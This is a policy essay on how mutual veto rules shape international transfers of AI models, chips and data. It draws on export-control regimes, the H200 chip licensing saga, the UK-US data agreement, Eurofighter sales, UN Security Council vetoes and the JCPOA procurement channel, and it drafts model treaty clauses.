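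Mutual vetoes reduce the number of transfers approved. If A accepts 80% of proposals, B accepts 70%, and they decide independently, both accept 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Depending on how much their objections overlap, that share can range from 50%, if they never object to the same transfer, to 70%, if A rejects only transfers that B also rejects. Adding more parties can lower it further, and five that each accept 80% independently would approve only about 33%.

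Linking transfers can get some of the blocked proposals approved. Out of 100 proposals in the independent case, B alone blocks 24, A alone blocks 14, and both reject 6. Suppose the laboratory wants another year of patient histories, which would be a gain of 5 for A but a loss of 2 for B because of the added risk to patients. B's agency wants an extension of the model to bacteria, which would be a gain of 4 for B but a loss of 1 for A because of a slight military use. Each proposal would be blocked on its own, but together they leave A better off by 4 and B better off by 2. If every one of A's 14 blocks could be paired with one of B's like this, 28 more transfers would go ahead, raising the total from 56 to 84. If half the pairs worked, the total would be 70.

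Even half may be optimistic. B might regard its promise to patients as non-negotiable, and some packages would leave one side worse off. Linking also gives each state a reason to invent objections so that it has something to trade.

### Why unanimity gets expensive

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. When few must agree, each member risks being harmed by the group's decisions. Buchanan and Tullock call these harms external costs. They fall as the required number rises, and reach zero under unanimity because nobody accepts a decision that leaves them worse off. But the costs of reaching a decision rise with the required number, and rise steeply near unanimity because the last few members can each demand large concessions in return for their consent. The best rule minimises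 the sum of the two costs. Unanimity therefore suits decisions that could badly harm a member, while ordinary decisions are better made with fewer members' agreement.

Bargaining is relatively easy between two parties. A and B can each hold out for a better deal, but neither has to make concessions to any other members. This is a reason to require unanimity between two parties, but it provides little support for requiring it in a large club.

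In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding one can never make change easier, and change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. But some additions make no difference. Suppose A wants the biology model's safeguards set at 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and B wants them at 4. A third state that prefers 6 will accept any change that both A and B prefer to the current rule, so its veto is redundant in Tsebelis's model.

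The model does not account for mistakes. A moderate third state with the error rates in the table would still wrongly stop harmless transfers, even though it would never object because of its values. For A and B, this makes a neutral state a poor choice for a third veto, though it might be quite useful as an adviser.

### Consent to permit and consent to restrict

Which party a unanimity rule favours depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If everyone must approve a transfer, the most cautious party decides whether it goes ahead, but if everyone must agree to a restriction, the party most willing to take risks decides whether it is imposed. Western governments have tried both rules for strategic technology.

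COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from Communist states. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the committee for an exception, but any other member could block it by objecting. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States opposed exceptions for the Soviet Union for about a decade, so its allies had to either accept American policy or break the rules.

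Some companies broke COCOM's rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. COCOM's veto depended on exporters declaring their sales truthfully, but these exporters described the equipment as a simpler model that needed no exception, so no other member had a chance to object.

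The Wassenaar Arrangement took over in 1996, with Russia among its founders, and now has 42 members. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), so a single member can block an addition. Each government decides on its own export licences. Members inform each other about certain refusals, and about some approvals of sales that another member has recently refused, but none can stop another's export.

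With 42 members, consensus is hard to reach even without hostility. If each member independently accepted 99% of proposals, only 66% would pass. A hostile member makes consensus far harder. Western officials say that Russia has blocked most significant additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check each case. Minor updates have continued.

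Like-minded governments, including Spain, Britain and France, got around the blockage by writing very similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking into their national rules. The United States followed in September 2024 and relaxed its licensing for exports to countries with equivalent controls. A year later the European Commission added items of this kind to the EU's common list. Governments could do this because Wassenaar members had kept the power to restrict exports on their own. But the lists may now diverge, and a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that has not adopted the new controls.

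A and B face the same choice when they write their own rules. Both states should have to approve a delivery. The rule for adding items to the covered list is harder to choose. If both must agree, the less worried state can keep a new item off the list forever, as Russia can in Wassenaar. If either can add items alone, B could bring the laboratory's whole catalogue under its veto, and the laboratory would never sign. Requiring both to agree is probably the less bad option, because A can still refuse under its own law to export an unlisted item.

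### Two permits for one chip

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China show how double licensing works. The US had barred these sales. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved customers could buy the chip, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such licences, but it now judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that the company has shipped to US customers. A US-based laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its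 customers so that no banned organisation gets remote access, and the applicant must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) notes two further limits. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports to China from other countries, and Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips into the US. The duty affects trade with China because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the US for testing.

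China had its own conditions. In late January it approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, worth about $10 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *China Approves Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chip, Easing Tension With U.S*. Officials required buyers to explain what they needed the chips for, and to use Chinese chips for some training and for most inference (running a finished model). These conditions were meant to protect the Chinese chip industry, while Washington's were meant to protect American supply and security.

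The State Department then intervened. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that a national security review was delaying the sales in early February, after both Trump and Beijing had approved them. Chinese customers stopped ordering until they knew what conditions they would face. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in January that would let Congress oversee such sales much as it oversees arms sales. Counting one veto per country would miss the State Department and Congress.

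By mid-May the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. A source in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was partly prompted by changes on the American side. The source could not say which changes. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

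ByteDance and Tencent received their first reported deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 reported in May, and most of it had to stay outside the mainland. This is consistent with CNA's later report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, in which two people familiar with the matter say that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

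In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about a quarter of the value of the batch Beijing approved in January, and its forecast now includes no such sales. As of early December, the US allows some sales, Beijing is holding back large imports, and Nvidia has withdrawn.

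### What 879,868 approvals mean

In the same month, it became public that the US had approved the shipment of a much larger number, 879,868 advanced chips, to Chinese companies. The figure comes from a record of licence applications that BIS gave to Congress. The chairman of the House committee that oversees export controls released it on November 19 under a power in the export control law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

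The record counts permissions and doesn't show how many chips arrived. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) explains that the record runs to May 11, 2026 and covers 21 approved applications for two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Companies had asked for more than 3.44 million chips. The record's total combines exports from the US, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country, so it can't be used as a customs figure. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), gives part of the breakdown, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent's total is twice the limit per customer reported in May. The inclusion of AMD chips and of transfers within a country might explain the difference, but the published accounts don't establish whether it does.

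So Washington approved roughly a quarter of what companies requested, and Beijing then held back most of what Washington had approved. Not all of the blocked deliveries should count as wrongful stops. China wants to depend less on American chips, and from that standpoint keeping them out is the purpose of the policy.

The second permit did little about the harm Washington worried about most. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October. Beijing had no reason to stop that sale. The arithmetic for two independent reviewers applies only when both are looking for the same harm, and although both governments were checking H200 exports, only Washington was checking for military use.

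The same article shows how informal contacts took the place of an agreement. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter passed their position on to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result. The buyers thus had some input into the American conditions through Nvidia, while the Chinese government developed its own conditions separately.

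No one could rely on the rules staying the same, either. The November rule on remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026) covers foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may now find it harder to rent the same computing power abroad.

A mutual veto could have required each government to give one answer for all its departments, and to state its conditions before Nvidia built and shipped hundreds of thousands of chips. It would not have made Beijing want more American chips.

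### The clause for A and B

Two vetoes are enough for A and B. A further veto for the laboratory or the health agency would only let each interfere with the other's side of the exchange. Outside scientists can find errors without a veto. B's patients are a harder case, because their government may not defend their privacy as firmly as they would. But if they had a veto, A would be negotiating with two parties in B that might want different things, so B should resolve any disagreement with its patients before it answers A.

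> **Clause 2. Who may block** (1) Only State A and State B may block a covered transfer under this agreement, and either may do so alone. (2) Each State names one office to answer for all its ministries and agencies. That office must obtain every permit the State's own law requires before it approves a transfer. (3) The laboratory and the health agency may each decline to hand over what they own, but neither may block a delivery by the other or by a third party. (4) Either State may consult outside experts and patients' representatives, but they have no veto. (5) The States may approve several covered transfers as a package, in which case none goes ahead unless all do. (6) Both States must consent to adding an item to Clause 1 or removing one. (7) Another State may join only if both States consent, and may then block only transfers of what it has supplied.

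## Limiting the grounds for a veto

Under Clause 2, neither A nor B needs a reason to block a covered transfer, so B could still hold up a harmless update to win its fishing rights. Drafters who want to keep a veto but prevent this kind of bargaining usually restrict what a party may use the veto for.

### What each restriction costs

The most direct way to limit a veto is to list the only grounds on which it may be used. If B may block a transfer only to keep patients' records from the police, it can no longer block one over fish. But like a list of covered items, a list of grounds will have gaps, and drafters who worry about them tend to add a broad phrase such as "essential interests", which permits most of the reasons the list was meant to exclude.

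A duty to give reasons is a milder limit. The International Court of Justice applied one in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France. Djibouti had asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died there in 1995. A treaty let either state refuse such a request if it thought its security or other essential interests were at risk, but it had to explain the refusal. The Court largely let France judge its own interests, but found it in breach for not giving Djibouti its reasons. The Court noted that giving reasons lets the refusing state show its good faith and lets the other state see how to change its request. The duty is awkward when the reason is itself secret, and here the French investigating judge had refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The penalty was also slight, since the Court ordered nothing beyond the finding of a breach.

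A minimum-share rule denies a veto to any party that contributed less than a set share. This stops the maker of one small part from controlling a whole product, but the size of a contribution is a poor guide to the harm a transfer could cause. For example, one patient's record could be a millionth of a training set and still be recoverable from the finished model.

The agreement can also require a party to propose conditions before it refuses a transfer. For example, A might accept an update if the health agency runs it on computers that the army institute cannot access. This duty makes it harder for a state to use a veto as leverage for something unrelated, such as fishing rights, because the other side may accept the conditions. But a state that would object under any conditions has to spend weeks pretending to negotiate.

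The last device is to charge a state for each veto. Suppose B has no real objection to a transfer but expects that blocking it will win fishing concessions worth $3 million. A $5 million charge makes that veto unprofitable. But it also deters B from vetoing a transfer that it honestly expects to do $4 million of harm to its patients, and a rich state can pay the charge and veto anyway.

### Death sentences and speech cases

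The UK-US Data Access Agreement, signed on October 3, 2019, contains a veto based on two declared values. The agreement was made under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that allows agreements that let police in one country order emails and other data directly from companies in the other. Britain opposes the death penalty, and the US constitution protects some speech that British law punishes, so each government wanted a say over how the other's prosecutors used the data.

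Article 8(4) of the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* lets a government declare that a certain use of the data may affect its "essential interests". The other government must then obtain permission before using the data in that way. The first government may agree, agree with conditions, or refuse.

Under letters that the two governments exchanged on the day of signing, American prosecutors need British permission to use the data as evidence in a case where they seek the death penalty. The request goes from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs to the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, the two offices named in the US Department of Justice's *Landmark US-UK Data Access Agreement Enters Force* (2022). According to a British government memorandum that Statewatch published, officials then assess the case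 under the government's rules for helping foreign police and courts, and a minister decides.

The American ground is harder to apply, because lawyers can argue over whether a prosecution raises a free speech concern. The US letter therefore lists provisions of six British statutes, covering offences such as encouraging terrorism, stirring up hatred and sending grossly offensive messages. For other offences, British officials should consult Washington if they have reason to expect an objection, and they need permission if Washington confirms one. The US may also add statutes to the list on its own, by written notice. B would be unwise to accept such a term from A, since it would let A widen its own veto.

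On a third sensitive subject, the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, Britain has no veto. The US promised only to inform Britain before using the data.

Even in death penalty cases, the veto covers only the use of data as evidence in the prosecution's case. On a plain reading, American authorities may therefore use a suspect's emails to find a witness and then call that witness in a capital trial. They may also keep using the data for other purposes after a refusal, so refusing gives a government little leverage in an unrelated dispute. If talks about a dispute fail, either government may take the broader step of declaring that the agreement no longer applies to a whole category of orders, but neither may bring the dispute before a court.

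None of the published accounts cited here mentions a request for permission under Article 8(4). According to Lawfare, Britain had sent US companies 20,142 requests for data by October 2024. Of these, 20,105 were made under its surveillance law, and most of that group were wiretap orders. British courts generally do not admit wiretaps as evidence, so few of these requests could lead to a use that needs American permission. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about whether the clause works.

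An older case, under the ordinary procedure for legal assistance, is more informative. In 2015 the US asked Britain for evidence against a man suspected of involvement in the murder of British and American citizens in Syria. FLAC's *UK Supreme Court finds sharing of intelligence with US authorities which could* (2020) recounts that the Home Secretary asked for assurances against the death penalty and the US refused. Britain shared the material anyway, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that this broke data protection law. Britain could then no longer share evidence without the assurance. That August the US attorney general promised not to seek the death penalty, and Britain supplied its evidence. The US prosecution went ahead, and an American court later sentenced the man to life in prison.

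### Objecting to a partner's arms sales

France and Germany had a comparable conflict over weapons. France kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia after Germany stopped because of the war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. According to DW's *Germany, France reach arms export deal*, Germany's halt gave it an effective veto over jointly made systems and hindered plans for new tanks and combat jets. A single German component could be enough to block a sale. Janes relays reports that Germany blocked deliveries to Saudi Arabia of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile whose propulsion system comes from a German company.

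The two governments agreed on limits in October 2019. A September 2021 treaty extended the arrangement to Spain, and Britain joined on December 5, 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023).

The *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), a treaty published by the UK government, first covers weapons that governments develop together. A state that wants to sell one abroad must inform its partners well before formal negotiations begin. A partner may object only in exceptional situations, when the sale "compromises its direct interests or its national security", and must do so within two months. The governments then immediately hold high-level talks, and the objecting state must make every effort to propose alternatives. The same grounds and deadline apply to projects that companies run together, but the treaty does not require the objecting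 state to propose alternatives for these.

No one is assigned to decide whether an objection fits the grounds. A permanent body can discuss differences, but the treaty gives it no power to overrule a member. A partner that objects in time and does not give way in the talks can therefore still hold up the sale.

For other components, the ordinary rules apply only if the parts make up at least 20% of the final product's value. If a French company builds a €10 million vehicle with €1.5 million of German parts, Germany must license the parts without delay unless its direct interests or national security are at stake. With €2.5 million of German parts, the ordinary rules apply. The treaty excludes certain goods from the 20% rule whatever their value, such as machine guns, ammunition, tank turrets and engines for military aircraft. The company that assembles the final product calculates the shares.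 It has an interest in staying below 20%, but one government may ask another to confirm the figures.

### The Eurofighter sales

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter combat jet together, and each can veto its sale, according to an AFP report in Dawn. On paper, though, a 1986 agreement bars the partners from obstructing each other's sales, according to the German government's account to members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien* (2006). A country that refuses to supply its parts must let the seller set up another source and must pay for it if necessary.

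But German law also requires an export permit for every German-built part, and the government told parliament that it could refuse a permit. Germany's veto came from its own licensing law. In practice the partners had double licensing, despite an agreement meant to prevent its effects.

Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent in 2018 for nearly 50 more Typhoon jets. Germany blocked the sale that year and lifted its objection only in January 2024. Turkey asked for 40 jets in March 2023, and Germany approved the export about 28 months later, in July 2025, according to Avaz's *Njemačka odobrila prodaju borbenih aviona Eurofighter Turskoj*, which cites Der Spiegel. Britain signed a £5.4 billion contract with Turkey in October 2025 for 20 aircraft and weapons (Taylor, 2025, *Typhoon aircraft deal signed between United Kingdom and Türkiye*). Saudi Arabia had not ordered its jets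 by February 2026, though talks were continuing, according to FlightGlobal's *BAE officials upbeat over follow-on Typhoon prospect with Saudi Arabia*.

The Eurofighter partners' own agreement and German law governed both disputes. The Franco-German agreement did not apply, because Britain was the seller in both cases and joined that agreement only after Germany had lifted both blocks. It could apply to future Eurofighter sales, since the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the new rules can cover existing joint programmes, but Italy, another Eurofighter partner, is not a party.

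If the treaty had applied, the 20% rule would not have helped Britain, because it does not cover joint government programmes and Germany's share of production was about 30%, according to the members of parliament who questioned the German government. The deadline would have helped somewhat more, since Germany would have had to announce an objection within two months, but Germany could still have refused to withdraw it.

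The limited grounds might have mattered most. Khashoggi's murder and the war in Yemen were serious reasons not to arm Saudi Arabia, but neither obviously threatened Germany's national security. Germany would have had to argue that its "direct interests" include not supplying a government that does such things. If partners accepted that argument, the phrase would rule out very few objections, but if they rejected it, the treaty would prevent a state from objecting on human rights grounds.

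The price on refusal seems to have had little effect. None of the accounts cited here reports that Britain made Germany pay for another supplier. Such a price works only when the seller can replace the objector in time. Germany makes the centre section of the fuselage, and a replacement factory would probably have taken years to set up. Meanwhile, a customer could turn to France, which can sell its Rafale jet without asking anyone, as Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia* points out.

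### A veto without grounds

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a substantive decision without giving a reason. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 and the US 94. The great powers would not have joined the UN without this right. In 1945 they did not specify grounds for a veto but gave a reassurance, quoted in *GA Res 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate*, that nobody should assume they would use it "willfully to obstruct the operation of the Council".

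The UN Charter contains one restriction on who may vote in the Security Council. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but no outside body enforces this rule. Members followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 failures to abstain between then and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960.

In 2012 five small states proposed that a permanent member should explain each veto, but they withdrew the proposal after the permanent members and some others opposed it. Ten years later, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 by consensus. It requires the Assembly to debate the matter within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The vetoing state may speak first but doesn't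 have to speak, though every one has spoken so far, according to Security Council Report.

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, last updated in August 2026) counts 20 occasions when permanent members have used the veto since the resolution. The Assembly held 14 debates under the new rule, none of which produced a resolution, and dealt with the other six cases in emergency sessions.

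Vetoes have not become rarer either. In 2024 permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. This doesn't prove that the debates have no effect, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza led to many contested drafts, and nobody knows how many vetoes there would have been without the debates. Some delegates see indirect benefits. Denmark suggested in one debate that pressure from the Council's elected members may have helped to rescue aid deliveries to Syria after a Russian veto in July 2022. But the Council had already agreed on the deliveries when the Assembly met, so the debate can't have caused the agreement. The evidence suggests that the resolution gets vetoing states to explain themselves in public, but there is no good evidence that it makes them use the veto less.

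### Disguised motives

A determined state can hide almost any motive behind a permitted ground. B, whose real concern is still fish, would claim that the update endangers patients' privacy.

The UN Charter limits the grounds for rejecting a new member to matters such as whether the applicant is peace-loving and able to carry out its obligations. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others, but it accepted that nobody can control a voter's private reasons. States nevertheless kept bargaining over admissions until December 1955, when the UN admitted 16 countries in a single deal. The Soviet Union cast 96 vetoes during the Cold War, 37 of them on membership applications. In 2022 Russia told the General Assembly that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and rarely from disagreements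 of principle.

Even when a government explains its decision honestly, it can be hard for others to tell. Germany's decision to drop its objection to the Saudi jets has two explanations, which could both be true. Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock cited Saudi Arabia's role in Middle East security after the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. The analyst Housniya Jbeily told Shephard Media's *Sky high diplomacy* that Britain and Italy had probably pressed Germany to give way.

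A party can challenge a veto without knowing the motive behind it if it can test the stated reason. If B claims that an update leaks patients' records, testers can try to recover a record from it. If they fail, B has to drop the veto or give another reason, and each new reason will be harder to believe. Judges can test broader claims in a similar way. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel heard Russia's defence that its restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit protected its essential security interests. The panel let Russia define those interests in good faith, but checked whether an emergency existed and whether the restrictions could plausibly be related to it. It ruled for Russia because there was a real emergency.

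A stated reason also sets a precedent. If A blocks the biology model because B's army doctors would use it, and then licenses the same model to a friendly army, B can show that military use was not the real objection. A state could avoid this exposure by applying a false reason consistently, but it would then have to forgo transfers it wants.

The agreement can also make a false reason for a veto less useful. If a veto applies only to the use in question, as in the British and American arrangement, B can stop the laboratory from sharing records with the police but cannot hold up a software fix for the hospitals. B then has much less to bargain with over fish.

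All of these replies are weakest against a ground like national security, where a state can say its evidence is secret, and much stronger against specific, testable grounds.

### The clause for A and B

A and B can therefore leave out "essential interests" as a ground for a veto. Each has declared one concern, which is military use for A and patients' privacy for B. They also need a safety ground, because the biology model might turn out to help someone design a pathogen. Clause 1 already provides for a test that could reveal this. A closed list will still miss something, but both states can agree to add a ground later.

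A minimum share based on value would work poorly for AI capabilities and data. Nobody can say what fraction of a model's value comes from one dataset, and the agency could add other training data until the biology model's outputs fell below any percentage. The resulting model's capabilities are a better measure. If it is no more capable than a model anyone can download, A gains nothing by blocking it.

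They should also leave out any fee for refusing a transfer. A fee would burden the poorer state more, and B might have to pay for keeping its promise to patients.

> **Clause 3. Grounds and reasons** (1) State A may block a covered transfer if it would allow military use of a covered item. State B may block one if it would give police access to patients' records or allow anyone to identify a patient. Either State may block one if an agreed test shows that it would seriously help someone cause mass casualties, or if the recipient cannot keep the item secure. Neither State may block a transfer on any other ground unless both have agreed to add that ground. (2) A State that blocks a transfer must give the other State's office a written statement of the ground, the facts and the use or recipient it objects to. (3) Before blocking a transfer, a State must propose conditions under which it would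 approve, or explain why none would be enough. (4) A block applies only to the uses and recipients that the ground concerns, if the parties can separate them from the rest of the transfer. (5) A State may not object to a military or police use that it permits for comparable models or records of its own. (6) State A may not block the transfer of a model trained on the biology model's outputs if that model scores no higher on the agreed test than a freely available one. (7) Neither State may make its approval depend on a matter outside this agreement. Packages under Clause 2 may contain only covered transfers.

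## Deadlines and the meaning of silence

Clause 3 requires a State to give reasons when it blocks a transfer, but a State could avoid this by not answering. Whether that works depends on the default, which is what happens to a transfer if the parties do not decide in time. If silence counts as refusal, B can hold up an update to win its fishing rights without ever naming a ground, but if it counts as approval, the weights can go abroad because A's office overlooked a message.

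### Why the default matters more than the vote

Suppose A's office receives 200 proposals a year, has time to read 50, and objects to 5 of those. If silence counts as approval, 195 transfers go ahead, but if it counts as an objection, only 45 do. The officials reach the same conclusions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the 150 proposals they didn't read.

Silence has already mattered in the AI cases of 2026. China held back H200 chips just by withholding import permits. The US government reportedly said nothing before Fable 5 was released, and no rule defined what this silence meant, so the government could still stop the model afterwards.

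### The no-objection procedure, step by step

In a no-objection procedure, a chair or secretariat sends a proposal to every member with a date and hour by which to object. Each member can approve, object or say nothing, and some versions also let members ask for information or more time. If the deadline passes without an objection, the chair declares the proposal adopted, and nobody has to meet or vote. If a member objects in time, the proposal fails or goes back to negotiation.

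Treating silence as consent is quick, and it lets a government tolerate a decision that it would not want to vote for in public. NATO, which decides by consensus, calls this a silence procedure. In February 2003 its secretary general, George Robertson, used one for a decision to start planning the defence of Turkey in case of war in Iraq. France and Belgium objected before the deadline, with Germany's support. The procedure had quickly shown who objected, but the allies had to settle the disagreement in a committee to which France did not belong, which approved the planning six days later.

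Requests for more information are harder to handle than objections, because a member that makes one has neither agreed nor objected. If a request pauses the deadline indefinitely, the member can block the transfer without ever having to justify an objection.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set a deadline in days for almost every step. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, it could buy nuclear and dual-use goods openly through a "procurement channel". EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, contains the main rules. The Joint Commission (2016), which oversaw the deal, added working procedures in January 2016.

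A company had to apply through its government, which sent the proposal to the UN Security Council with a description of the item, the names and addresses of seller and buyer, and a certificate in which an Iranian authority stated the item's intended use. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) says that the group would probably reject an incomplete file, and that any translation took place before the review period began, so the official deadlines understate the real wait.

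The Council passed the file to a coordinator from the EU, who had no vote and had one working day to forward it to the working group. The group's members were the six powers and Iran, so the buyer's government was among the reviewers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also received the file if the goods were for Iran's nuclear programme.

Each member had 20 working days to approve, reject or ask for more time. If all seven approved, the coordinator sent the Council a favourable recommendation without waiting for the deadline. Any member could extend the review by 10 working days. Silence counted as approval only at the end of day 30.

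A single rejection was normally enough to stop a sale. Two members could ask within five working days to refer the case to the Joint Commission, which then had 10 working days to decide by consensus. The objecting state also sat on the Commission and could refuse again, but the rules said it should supply relevant information about its objection. The other members could therefore use a referral to try to persuade the objector, but they could not overrule it.

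In the final step, under Security Council resolution 2231, a recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Silence at this stage confirmed whatever the working group had recommended, whether approval or refusal. Any one of the five permanent members could protect a recommendation by vetoing a resolution to reject it. The longest route took 30 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 50 working days, or ten weeks.

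A few transfers did not need approval. A government helping to redesign Iran's Arak reactor, for example, only had to give ten days' notice and make sure it could check how Iran used the equipment. The other parties wanted this work done because the new design would produce less weapons-grade plutonium.

### Who could read the file

Files could contain a seller's trade secrets, and some of the governments reading them had companies at home that competed with the seller. Under the Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality*, the coordinator marked these files "PWG in Confidence", and the members had to prevent leaks and not use what they read for commercial advantage. The statement sets no penalty for breaking these promises.

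The coordinator forwarded every approval and rejection to the whole group, so members could not hide their votes from each other. After a refusal, the coordinator could send the members' questions to the exporting state, which could answer them in a new application.

A and B would need stricter rules because the file on the biology model would include test results showing what it can do with pathogens, and a leak of those results could itself help someone cause harm.

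### Why so few states used the channel

By June 2018, two and a half years after the channel opened, it had received only 37 requests, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. Reviewers had approved 24 and rejected 3, applicants had withdrawn 7, and 3 were still under review. The approval rate among decided cases was 89%, although some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a rejection.

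Delay is one possible explanation for the low number. VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2018), an account of an event co-hosted by a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports that the channel added an average of about 50 days to national licensing. If these were calendar days, they match the 30 working days in the group plus five in the Council, so a typical case may have taken all the time ordinarily allowed. Speakers at the event called the channel uncomplicated, but several of them helped to run it. Even so, seven extra weeks seem unlikely to deter most buyers of specialised equipment that already needs an export licence.

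A better explanation is that global banks were reluctant to deal with Iran at all, and even more reluctant to finance dual-use goods. The Washington Institute adds that some exporters probably didn't know the channel existed.

Smuggling also played a part. The United Arab Emirates told the UN that between May 2016 and December 2017 it had seized four shipments of dual-use items for Iran, including tungsten, capacitors and a titanium rod. Iran answered such concerns by saying that exporting states were responsible for seeking approval, but it could have refused goods that arrived without approval. The seizures show that some trade avoided the channel, but not how much, and the banks' reluctance would have reduced legitimate trade even without smuggling.

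The United States left the deal in May 2018 and lost its seat in the group, so it had to rely on the remaining members to reject purchases that worried it. It also brought back its own sanctions, which exposed many companies using the channel to penalties. The departure cannot explain the low numbers of the first two years, but it probably helps explain what followed. Sekeris (2025), in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, passed on a report that the group had held 99 meetings and had no proposals under review during the previous six months. That September, the older UN sanctions returned under the deal's snapback rule, which restores restrictions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

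### Holds without an end date

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in resolution 661 and created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the ban. This "661 Committee" decided by consensus. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods, and the committee reviewed the contracts.

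*The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) reports on an independent inquiry into the programme. It explains that the committee reviewing contracts used a no-objection procedure. Unless a member placed a hold, a contract for food or medicine passed after two days and any other contract after seven.

A hold had no time limit, and the other fourteen members could not overrule it. Saying nothing during the first week counted as approving the contract, but a member that had placed a hold could block the contract indefinitely by saying nothing more. Some contracts from before December 1999 were still on hold in May 2002.

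The value of contracts on hold grew for years. Agence France Presse (2000) gives UN figures of $1.64 billion at the end of May 2000, about a tenth of the value of everything Iraq had submitted. By October the total was more than $2 billion. It reached $3.7 billion in May 2001, according to UN News' *Iraq* (2001), which also reports that the US then lifted 410 holds, worth $703.5 million, in a single decision.

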